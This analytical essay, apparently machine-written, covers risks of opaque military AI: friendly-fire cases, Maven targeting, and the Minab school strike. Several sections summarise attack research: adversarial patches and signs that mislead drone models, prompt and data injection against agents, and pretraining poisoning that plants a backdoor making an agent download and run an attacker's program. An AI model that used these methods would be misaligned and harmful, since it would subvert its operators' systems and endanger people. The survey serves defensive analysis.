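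The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait for a hostile missile. The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered radar-homing missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's signal asking it to identify itself, most likely because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

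The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the aircraft, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because the crew had hardly any evidence against the computer's output. The lack of an answer from the Tornado even supported it. Their training, however, discouraged them from waiting for better evidence. The British investigators noted that the training had dealt with generic threats and had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

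The shootings are better evidence of a mismatch between a system's design and its surroundings. The Defense Science Board thought the automatic mode would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few real targets, friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A test that counted errors per flight would have made the system look excellent, because two wrongful shootings in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate.

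There is also some evidence of lost skills. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied" after 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles. The briefing attributes the decline to the choice of training and doesn't cite automation as a cause.

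The Patriot used criteria written by people rather than an opaque learned model, so the British investigators could say what was wrong with the criteria and how to tighten them. With a neural network, they would have had to infer the fault from its behaviour. But nobody had corrected the criteria before the war, even though people could read them. The aircraft identification system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

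The Patriot did not clearly make the coalition less secure either. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, one probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board judged the system's missile defence "a substantial success". It recommended more operator control and did not suggest withdrawing the system.

### The Gaza border before 7 October 2023

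Israel's barrier around Gaza combined an underground wall against tunnels with a fence, cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. On 7 October 2023 thousands of Hamas fighters broke through it, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli military's own investigators concluded that the border defences had created a false sense of security, and that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops there, as Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The army therefore had less backup when the barrier failed.

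Hamas also found a weak point that many of the defenders shared. According to INSS's *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, small drones carrying explosives landed on the generators of communications towers near the border, which left troops with blind spots and kept units from coordinating. The Spokesman-Review's *Hamas’ cheap, makeshift drones are outsmarting Israel’s high-tech military* reports that drones of a type available for as little as $6,500 also knocked out cameras and remote-controlled guns. Some posts that could have held out after other posts fell could not do so without the towers. An AI model shared across a force could be a similar weak point, although the towers failed because Hamas attacked them, not because they had a hidden fault.

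Learned models did not cause this failure either, and the barrier's limits were not hard to understand. The army says it designed the barrier to handle protests and small infiltrations, not a large surprise attack, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). In an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, a senior officer said the fence was only supposed to delay attackers by 15 minutes. About 122 million of an estimated five billion shekels was spent on the fence, and most of the rest was spent underground. The Defence Ministry replied that the fence met its requirements and that its sensors gave early warning. But the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, concluded that Israel had thought the barrier more fortified than it was, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Officials could easily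 make the same mistake with a classifier that nobody can explain, given that they overrated a fence whose builders could have explained its limits.

Trust in technology was probably not the main cause of the October 7 disaster. *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025) reports that the military mainly blamed itself for misreading Hamas's intentions and underestimating its capabilities. Planners had expected an invasion at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 routes. According to Lappin, a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and found in November 2025 that the surprise had not come from a lack of information. Ynet reports that reviewers rated the inquiry into the border's defensive concept as thorough and reliable, but the one into the army's wider view of Hamas as only partial or lacking in conclusions.

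Jones and Geist Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, give technology some of the blame. They argue that Israel's growing reliance on technical intelligence, including AI, seemingly reduced its reliance on human sources, though they say it remains unknown whether its agencies had any in Gaza. They also show that young conscripts saw Hamas fighters training to destroy border posts on their surveillance screens and reported it. One wrote three reports in the months before the attack. Senior officers dismissed such reports. Israeli intelligence had even obtained the invasion plan, but officers dismissed that too.

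### Do human forces have the same faults?

A defender of military AI could use the Gaza case against Khlaaf and West. People made the worst mistakes there. They shared a doctrine, much as drones share a model, and the military's investigators found that nobody had systematically tried to challenge it. Neuroscientists can't trace an officer's judgement through the brain any better than engineers can trace a classification through a network. If armies can rely on people, the argument goes, they can rely on opaque machines that do better.

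Khlaaf and West reject human performance as the standard for judging AI. They argue that AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people, so a system that matches the average person's error rate may still be unsafe. That is a good reason not to treat the average as sufficient, but the comparison still matters, because an army that rejects a targeting aid will have tired analysts do the work and needs to know how often they are wrong. If a machine makes half as many mistakes as they do, and its mistakes are no more serious and no more likely to happen together, opacity alone is not enough reason to reject it.

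The comparison with doctrine is fair but incomplete. Officers who attend the same academy still differ in temperament and experience, and they see events from different positions. Those differences give an army a chance to learn that it is wrong. Israel had that chance, because some of its lookouts doubted what their commanders believed, but wasted it. A thousand copies of one classifier, given the same image, will normally all return the same label. An army could get some variety from machines by running models trained on different data and having people examine the cases where the models disagree, though this costs more than running one model everywhere.

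People are also easier to question than the comparison with brains implies. Investigators could ask the Patriot crew what they saw and what they were trained to do. Such answers can be mistaken or self-serving, but investigators can check them against records and other witnesses. Armies have also had centuries to learn how soldiers fail, and they use shifts, drills and second opinions to guard against tiredness and panic. They have much less experience of how networks fail. However, engineers can run a network through the same scene thousands of times with small changes, which nobody could do with an officer.

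The reply is therefore a good argument against a general rule that armies should never rely on what they can't explain. It does much less to answer concerns about common-cause failure or the loss of backups. Those dangers depend on how many units share a fault and on what remains when they fail, and a low average error rate doesn't remove either danger. An army that fully accepts the reply could still have good reason to keep a second model and some crews who can do the job without any model.

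## Can an enemy exploit an AI system that its owner does not understand?

In the netting example, the enemy crews only reacted to their losses. An enemy can also set out to make an AI system fail by giving it inputs designed to mislead it, tampering with the data it learns from (known as poisoning), or compromising a company or file it depends on. Researchers have misled and poisoned many models in laboratories. There is much less public evidence from war, and the best of it concerns Russian trucks painted with stripes.

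### Misleading inputs

An attacker can increase a network's errors using much the same calculation that reduces them in training. The attacker changes the image instead of the network's weights, and the result may be a patch of odd colours that means nothing to a person.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patches on a program that finds cars in aerial images. In digital tests, strips placed around the car worked best, cutting the program's confidence by about 86%. With real cars and printed patches, a sheet on the roof worked better, cutting confidence by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee designed the patches with full knowledge of the program, an older civilian model, so an enemy who knew less would probably do worse.

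Owners can also train their systems against such attacks. In tests reported in *ARMOR* (2026), a patch with realistic lighting left an undefended aerial detector's confidence at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary retraining raised this to 0.38, and a method that pushed the network to learn features of the vehicle itself raised it to 0.75.

Some newer drones and robots use models that read text as well as images, and a written sign can mislead them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for the wording, colours, size and position that would make a model do what an attacker wanted. They tested the signs only on civilian systems. The signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of tests on software that tracks objects from the air, up to 72.8% of simulated emergency landings by a drone, and at least 87% of the best set of trials with a real robotic vehicle. The researchers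 didn't need the models' weights, but they knew the models' standing instructions and could try out signs beforehand.

In one example, a sign saying "Proceed" failed to make a driving model go while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. If the model had followed written rules, an engineer could have looked for the one that made colour matter. The owner of a neural network has to find such weaknesses by trial and error, as the attacker does, and the attacker needs to find only one. The owner may not notice the attack afterwards, because a missed vehicle looks much the same on a screen whether a patch or bad light caused the miss.

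AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, have a similar weakness. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Developers have made progress against this attack. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against agents that used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Attackers who planted false data instead succeeded 49.1% of the time. A filter that caught about a third of the hidden instructions caught none of the 108 pieces of false data.

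False data may be the greater worry for an army. A forged position report in an intelligence feed looks like any other report and contains no suspicious command. It could fool a human analyst too, but an analyst can explain why it seemed believable, and colleagues can learn from that.

Good results against known attacks may not last. By autumn 2026, people hired to attack models seemed to be running out of new ways to plant instructions, especially against Google's Gemini models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then built a more capable automated attacker, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. It reliably misled models that had seemed robust in public tests. A low attack success rate therefore partly reflects how good the attackers were.

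### Do better systems resist attack?

The board game Go is a good test of whether these weaknesses disappear as AI improves, because the best programs have been far stronger than any human player for years.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play well. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it lost to human amateurs. Its main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving the ring open to capture. Human experts learned the trick and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

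Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the weakness in three ways:

| Defence | Result against the old attack | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Train KataGo on positions that show the trick | It never lost to the original attacker | An updated attacker won 92% of games |
| Alternate between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds | It lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers | A new attacker won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
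| Replace the type of network | The same kind of trick still worked | The same kind of trick still worked |

The defences helped somewhat. The last attacker in the series won only 42% of games when the program from the nine rounds searched much further ahead before each move. But a beginner can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, which nobody could give KataGo. Its developers could only add examples, and the network didn't learn the general idea from them.

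The Go attackers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, and it stayed the same while they practised. An enemy would rarely have that kind of access to a secret targeting system, unless it captured a drone and got the software running. An army can also withdraw a system that performs badly for a few days. The experiments are strong evidence that high average performance doesn't protect a system from a determined opponent, but weaker evidence about how often an opponent would get the chance to practise.

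### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't access a finished model may be able to tamper with its training data. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears.

An attacker may not need more documents to poison a larger language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were given proportionally more text. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest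 model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is more a nuisance than a weapon. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers do before releasing a model, and they found that more training on clean data weakened a similar one.

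Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put a more dangerous backdoor through that further training. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for models with up to four billion weights, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a type of file location that could easily occur on the target's own machines, and it was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every request that contained the trigger. The largest agent gave the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of these requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

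On a standard set of ordinary requests, the poisoned agents never gave the command. They also did about as well on ability tests as agents trained on clean data. Someone who evaluated them in the usual way would have found nothing wrong. An inspector could at least search an ordinary program's code for the trigger, but a network stores the link between trigger and command somewhere among billions of numbers.

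The two studies do not show that 250 documents could take over a military agent. Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 documents for their main result. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the harmful command appeared for only 1.4% of requests. However, the attack grew stronger with model size across the range they tested, and nobody knows whether that trend continues in the most capable models, which are far larger.

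The poisoned documents also have to get into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders place on web pages they don't own, and Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such text can get through the collection process. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 443 million documents in a public training set for the output of a tool that website owners use to trap AI companies' crawlers in a maze of junk pages. It found only one such page, but texts from published poisoning attacks passed the filters almost as often as clean text did. The filters judge the quality of the writing, and a false document can be well written.

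Web poisoning mostly threatens language models. An enemy would find it harder to tamper with a classifier that an army trains on its own secret images, and would probably need help from someone inside the army or a contractor.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, spent several years studying how to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights and works best on small models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, and was more successful but took much more computing power. Neither has solved the problem for large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search. Even after finding a backdoor, engineers can't be sure of removing all of it.

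Reese and colleagues also found that models often develop such weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Shaya's radar networks had learned a similar shortcut, relying on the ground around a vehicle. An enemy who discovered such a shortcut could exploit it without touching the training data.

### "Mind the Gap" and commercial models

Armies usually keep records of where each part of a critical system came from, so they can check for tampering. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, can't meet this standard. Their developers train them on web pages by unknown authors and employ many people to label data and rate answers, any of whom could introduce a weakness by accident or on purpose. An army that builds on such a model exposes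 itself, and the systems it connects to the model, to these risks.

The AI Now Institute points out that the US military has quietly adopted AI for coding, data processing and resolving IT problems, and that even these mundane uses can introduce risks. For example, a compromised coding assistant might put a flaw into software that a weapon later depends on.

The AI supply chain has already had familiar kinds of security failure. Reese and colleagues report that attackers have placed models containing malicious code in public collections, and that researchers at the security company Wiz reached private customer files on an AI platform run by the software company SAP. Opacity makes such failures worse because a buyer can check that a model is identical to the one the supplier sent, but can't read the weights to check that the supplier's copy was clean. Hegseth's plan to give users new models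 within 30 days of release also leaves little time to inspect them.

Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models spread military capability to rivals. The models were trained on large amounts of personal data, which an enemy could use to identify and track people. Export controls on the weights would not prevent this, they argue, because outsiders can extract a model's training data or copy much of its behaviour just by asking it questions.

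This argument is less convincing as a case against military adoption. The models spread because they are sold to the public, and they would keep spreading even if every army stopped using them. A rival with good models of its own would also gain little. The paper acknowledges that its main examples of AI targeting, such as Lavender, are not foundation models.

If an army uses a model that anyone can buy, or a closely related one, an enemy can also practise by testing attacks on the public version in private, much as the Go researchers did with KataGo.

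Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armies may need to keep their models separate from commercial ones. They accept that separate models would still make mistakes and could leak data, and they claim that attackers could bypass any safeguard. The GPT-5.2 results show that safeguards can nearly eliminate one type of attack, but Kurakin and colleagues' work supports the broader worry that a better attacker will find another that works.

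### Defences that don't require understanding the model

Many military systems run on classified networks with no connection to the internet. That would stop Hu and colleagues' attack at its last step, because the agent couldn't download the attacker's program. But the model would still contain the backdoor, and a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish or bad advice could still work if the trigger reached it. This could easily happen, since intelligence analysts spend much of their time on material from the enemy.

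Hu and colleagues recommend watching what an agent does, because filtering the training data perfectly is difficult. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do harm. Its owner can run it in a closed environment, limit it to a list of approved commands and have a person confirm the risky ones. These controls don't require anyone to understand the model, but they help less with a model that only gives advice, because bad advice doesn't break any rule a computer could check.

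Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that one attack will disable everything. Suppose an enemy has an independent 2% chance of compromising each of three suppliers' models. It has a 0.0008% chance of compromising all three (0.02³), but about a 6% chance of compromising at least one (1 − 0.98³). Using several suppliers therefore helps if the army can manage without one of them, but hurts if a single compromised model can damage the whole network. The chances also may not be independent, since the attack on KataGo worked on other Go programs without changes.

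Armies fooled weapons long before AI. Flares draw heat-seeking missiles away from aircraft, and dummy tanks lead the enemy to waste bombs. An AI system should be compared with the weapon it would replace, which the enemy can also deceive. A system with several types of sensor is harder to fool, since paint that confuses a camera does little to hide a warm engine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is testing attacks on ground vehicles that carry cameras and laser sensors and on drones that carry ordinary and thermal cameras. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells the attacking team to consider effects on more than one sensor.

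### Does AI help the defender more?

An army can also use AI to protect its computers. Language models can find flaws in ordinary software and draft repairs, so adopting them could remove more flaws than it adds. Suppose a military network has 100 flaws that an enemy could exploit. If an AI tool finds 80 of them and engineers repair those, but the tool adds five new ones, 25 remain.

This calculation assumes that the army repairs the flaws in time. An enemy with an equally good tool can find the same 80 flaws, and if the army takes two months to install repairs, the enemy has two months to exploit the flaws. Weapons and old military computers can be especially slow to update. But an army that refused to use AI would still face that enemy, with fewer of its own flaws repaired.

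AI also helps defenders more with ordinary software than with neural networks. An engineer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but the usual remedy for a flaw in a neural network is more training, which did not reliably work for KataGo. AI can still find a network's weaknesses before an enemy does, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend automated attacks for that purpose. An enemy may also target the defensive tool itself. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector trained on poisoned data, which would ignore any attacker who included the trigger. An army will therefore probably gain most if it uses AI to repair ordinary software and keeps other defences in case the AI fails.

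### Evidence from war

In 2026, photographs showed Russian supply trucks in occupied Ukraine painted with black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was attacking such trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with drones whose software can point out possible targets to an operator. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* said the stripes were meant to confuse this software. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that Ukraine would need to retrain the software on thousands of images of painted trucks, and that Russia could then change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes soon appeared.

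Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) notes that the paint doesn't work against thermal cameras and makes the trucks easier for human drone pilots to see. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting to Russia's camouflage but gave no details. Neither report compares losses of painted and unpainted trucks.

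Even good loss figures might not show whether it works. Britain painted ships in similar patterns during the First World War to mislead submarine crews. According to Fast Company, the Admiralty found in 1918 that submarines had attacked painted ships on 1.47% of voyages and unpainted ones on 1.12%. But among torpedoed ships, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones.

The painted trucks are evidence that armies will try to create distribution shift, but weaker evidence that they can exploit a particular model's hidden weaknesses. The reports give no sign that the painters had studied the Ukrainian software, as the laboratory attackers had studied the models they attacked.

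There is even less public evidence of poisoning. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that searches of public model collections found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. DARPA's *SABER* page says that attacks on military AI have not been demonstrated in operational settings and that the risks are "largely unknown". The Pentagon has only recently begun to measure them. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a programme of about two years that will attack ground vehicles and then drones. DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

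One explanation for the lack of cases is that enemies have easier options, such as jamming a drone's radio link. But armies have reason to keep successful attacks secret, and a victim may not recognise one. If a carefully designed pattern makes a drone miss a truck, the drone's owner may well blame dust instead.

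## Do AI targeting systems pick the right targets?

An AI targeting system can direct an army to the wrong targets even when the enemy hasn't interfered with it. It is hard to tell how often this happens, partly because public claims about these systems mix up four measures. Output is the number of targets that a system and its users produce in a day. Identification is how often they label objects correctly. Aim is whether the weapon lands where they sent it. Effect is whether the strikes bring the country closer to its goals in the war.

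A force can do well on output and aim but still hit the wrong targets. For example, an analyst might mistake a bakery for an arms store, and a missile might then hit it accurately. Even a real arms store may be a poor target if the enemy emptied it last week. Governments and suppliers mostly publish figures for output.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI, because the video was accumulating faster than analysts could watch it. The project later led to Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built and American commands now use around the world. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the platform works.

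The platform collects data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals and puts it on one map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition networks draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Friendly forces and no-strike zones such as schools and hospitals appear in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report. An analyst confirms or rejects each label. Another program then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, time and fuel, and a user can order the strike and watch the result. A language model (Claude at the start of the 2026 war with Iran) answers questions in plain English and searches thousands of detections for patterns.

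Only some of Maven is opaque. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led it, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Much of the time saved may therefore come from ordinary software that puts data on one screen, and engineers can inspect and correct that software.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform. About 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. But this compares an exercise with a war, and it concerns efficiency rather than how often either cell chose the right targets.

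### The 60% figure

The best-known figures on Maven's ability to identify targets come from the same Bloomberg report. According to Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank in various types of imagery 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Air Force Times instead reports that Maven's rate dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven's training data had concentrated on deserts, so unfamiliar conditions probably explain some of the fall.

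These accounts don't give the number of images, the time the soldiers had, or how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank. The figures are also more than two years old. The defence website War on the Rocks found no newer public figures, and reports that the Pentagon has no independent means of measuring whether the gap has narrowed. It may well have narrowed, because image recognition has improved since 2024. Soldiers also told Probasco that when they noticed the software doing worse in changing weather, they worked with its developers to improve it quickly.

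Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven contains another example of distribution shift. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. An accuracy figure, high or low, is therefore of little use without the place and season in which it was measured.

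The comparison with soldiers may also understate Maven's usefulness, because analysts can't look at everything. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly over a set of images, analysts who identified 84% of the tanks they saw but only had time to review a tenth of the images would find 84. Maven, at 60%, would find 600 by reviewing every image, about seven times as many. But reviewing more images would also produce more false alarms, which the 60% figure doesn't count.

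### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It catches 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects. That gives 90 correct flags and 198 false ones, so only 31% of its flags are right (90 ÷ 288). Its maker could still truthfully advertise that it classified 98% of the objects correctly, because it also rightly ignored 9,702 objects that weren't targets.

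The flags are mostly wrong because real targets are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same system would produce 900 correct flags and 180 false ones, so 83% would be right. The same software can therefore work well against a column of tanks and badly in a city, even with equally good images. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes American planners making a similar argument about the Pacific. They reason that once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, nearly everything left in it belongs to the enemy, so a cruder algorithm is good enough.

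Human review can improve these results a great deal, provided that the reviewer can tell real targets from false ones:

| What the reviewer does with the 288 flags | Real targets approved | False targets approved | Share of approved targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Rejects 10% of flags, real and false alike | 81 | 178 | 31% |
| Rejects 10% of the real targets and half of the false ones | 81 | 99 | 45% |
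| Rejects 10% of the real targets and 90% of the false ones | 81 | 20 | 80% |

A reviewer who rejects flags at random makes the list shorter but no more accurate. Even the best reviewer in the table approves about one false target for every four real ones. No reviewer can recover the ten real targets that the system never flagged.

A reviewer needs time to do better than chance. Reviewing the 288 flags takes 24 hours of work at five minutes each, or about an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split that work, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each.

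The reviewer also needs information the system did not use. Someone looking at the same blurred image that fooled the network may make the same mistake, which a fresh photograph or a local business directory could reveal. The system's confidence score may not help. According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A general attributed the poor performance to the training data.

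Automation bias makes these problems worse, but reviews can fail without it. Even an attentive, sceptical officer would let many errors through with only 20 seconds and one old photograph.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Pentagon data cited by War on the Rocks.

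It is less clear how many of those targets AI found. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the first 1,000. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic denied that Claude drew up lists of targets. Manson gives an account between these two, in which the language models did not find targets in images but sped up the steps that lead to a decision.

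Some of the disagreement may be about what "generate" means. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, such as bases, which analysts have compiled over decades. If software ranked the entries on this list, matched them to weapons and wrote up the result, it produced 1,000 strike plans for targets that analysts had already found. The first day's total would then depend heavily on years of human work, and a war against an enemy that nobody had studied might start much more slowly.

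Even the gain in speed is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System, while War on the Rocks puts the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the 2003 pace was anywhere near half the 2026 pace, an air force without Maven could already manage far more than the tenth that CSIS's figure implies.

### The school in Minab

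On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The school had its own website. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter, but by 2016 a wall separated the two.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). It had not published the findings by October, when Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report does not appear to have been released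 since. The Senate Armed Services Committee had tried to force its release by voting to limit Hegseth's travel funds, Amnesty International USA reported.

Most of what the public knows about the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises the lapses they described to Bloomberg. The intelligence was out of date, although satellite images had shown changes at the site for nearly a decade. The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to check targets, and with Maven's help, staff did in minutes much of the work that used to take hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

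One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never received the warning.

The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but they did not claim that AI chose the school. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

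Albergotti had argued in March that people were to blame, and that AI probably would not have made this mistake. An internet search would have found the school, and software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the new walls and the separate entrance. Reviewers would normally request such a comparison only if they had noticed something odd, and their outdated information gave them little reason to request one.

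In all of these accounts, the error began with people and old data, but they differ over whether trust in the software weakened the checks that might have caught it. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources had taken part in the investigation, while Albergotti's were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the report they describe is secret. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes, citing The New York Times, that Claude may have had no part in this strike.

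If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff relied on a check that the software wasn't making. This is a simple form of opacity, and a clear list of what Maven does and doesn't check might have been enough to avoid it, without anyone needing to understand a neural network. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tool had already found some anomalies. That supports Albergotti's view that AI can catch such errors, but it also suggests that the Pentagon went to war without a useful check that its supplier could build within months.

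The missiles probably worked as intended. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that they almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given. Better aim would not have saved anyone in the school and could have made the strike deadlier.

We can't tell from one disaster how often the system fails, and nobody has published a count of mistaken strikes for the whole campaign. Minab was probably not the only mistake in the 13,000 strikes. If it were, the error rate would be below 0.01%, which no earlier air campaign is likely to have matched. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission examined just two strikes, Minab and one that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, and found reasonable grounds to believe that both were war crimes. The White House dismissed the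 mission's work.

### What did 13,000 strikes achieve?

Independent assessments of the campaign are scarce, and AI's contribution is difficult to separate from other factors. Ferguson thinks the United States lost the war or at best fought to a stalemate, but he blames a shortage of drones rather than poor targeting.

Hitting 1,000 targets on the first day didn't prevent a very large Iranian retaliation, although the retaliation might have been larger without those strikes. The Army investigated an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the inquiry describes Iran's bombardment of American bases in the opening hours as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. American and allied forces intercepted most of it.

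Jon Bateman, who once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and hosts the podcast with Manson, compares target totals to the body counts that the Pentagon mistook for progress in earlier wars. Manson adds that a planner who only asks AI for more targets may never ask harder questions, such as whether the enemy will keep fighting, which Russia misjudged in Ukraine.

The outcome of a war is a poor test of a targeting system, because a government can hit every target it intended to and still lose if it chose the wrong aims. A fairer test would compare planners' predictions with something the strikes were meant to change directly, such as the number of missiles Iran could launch each day.

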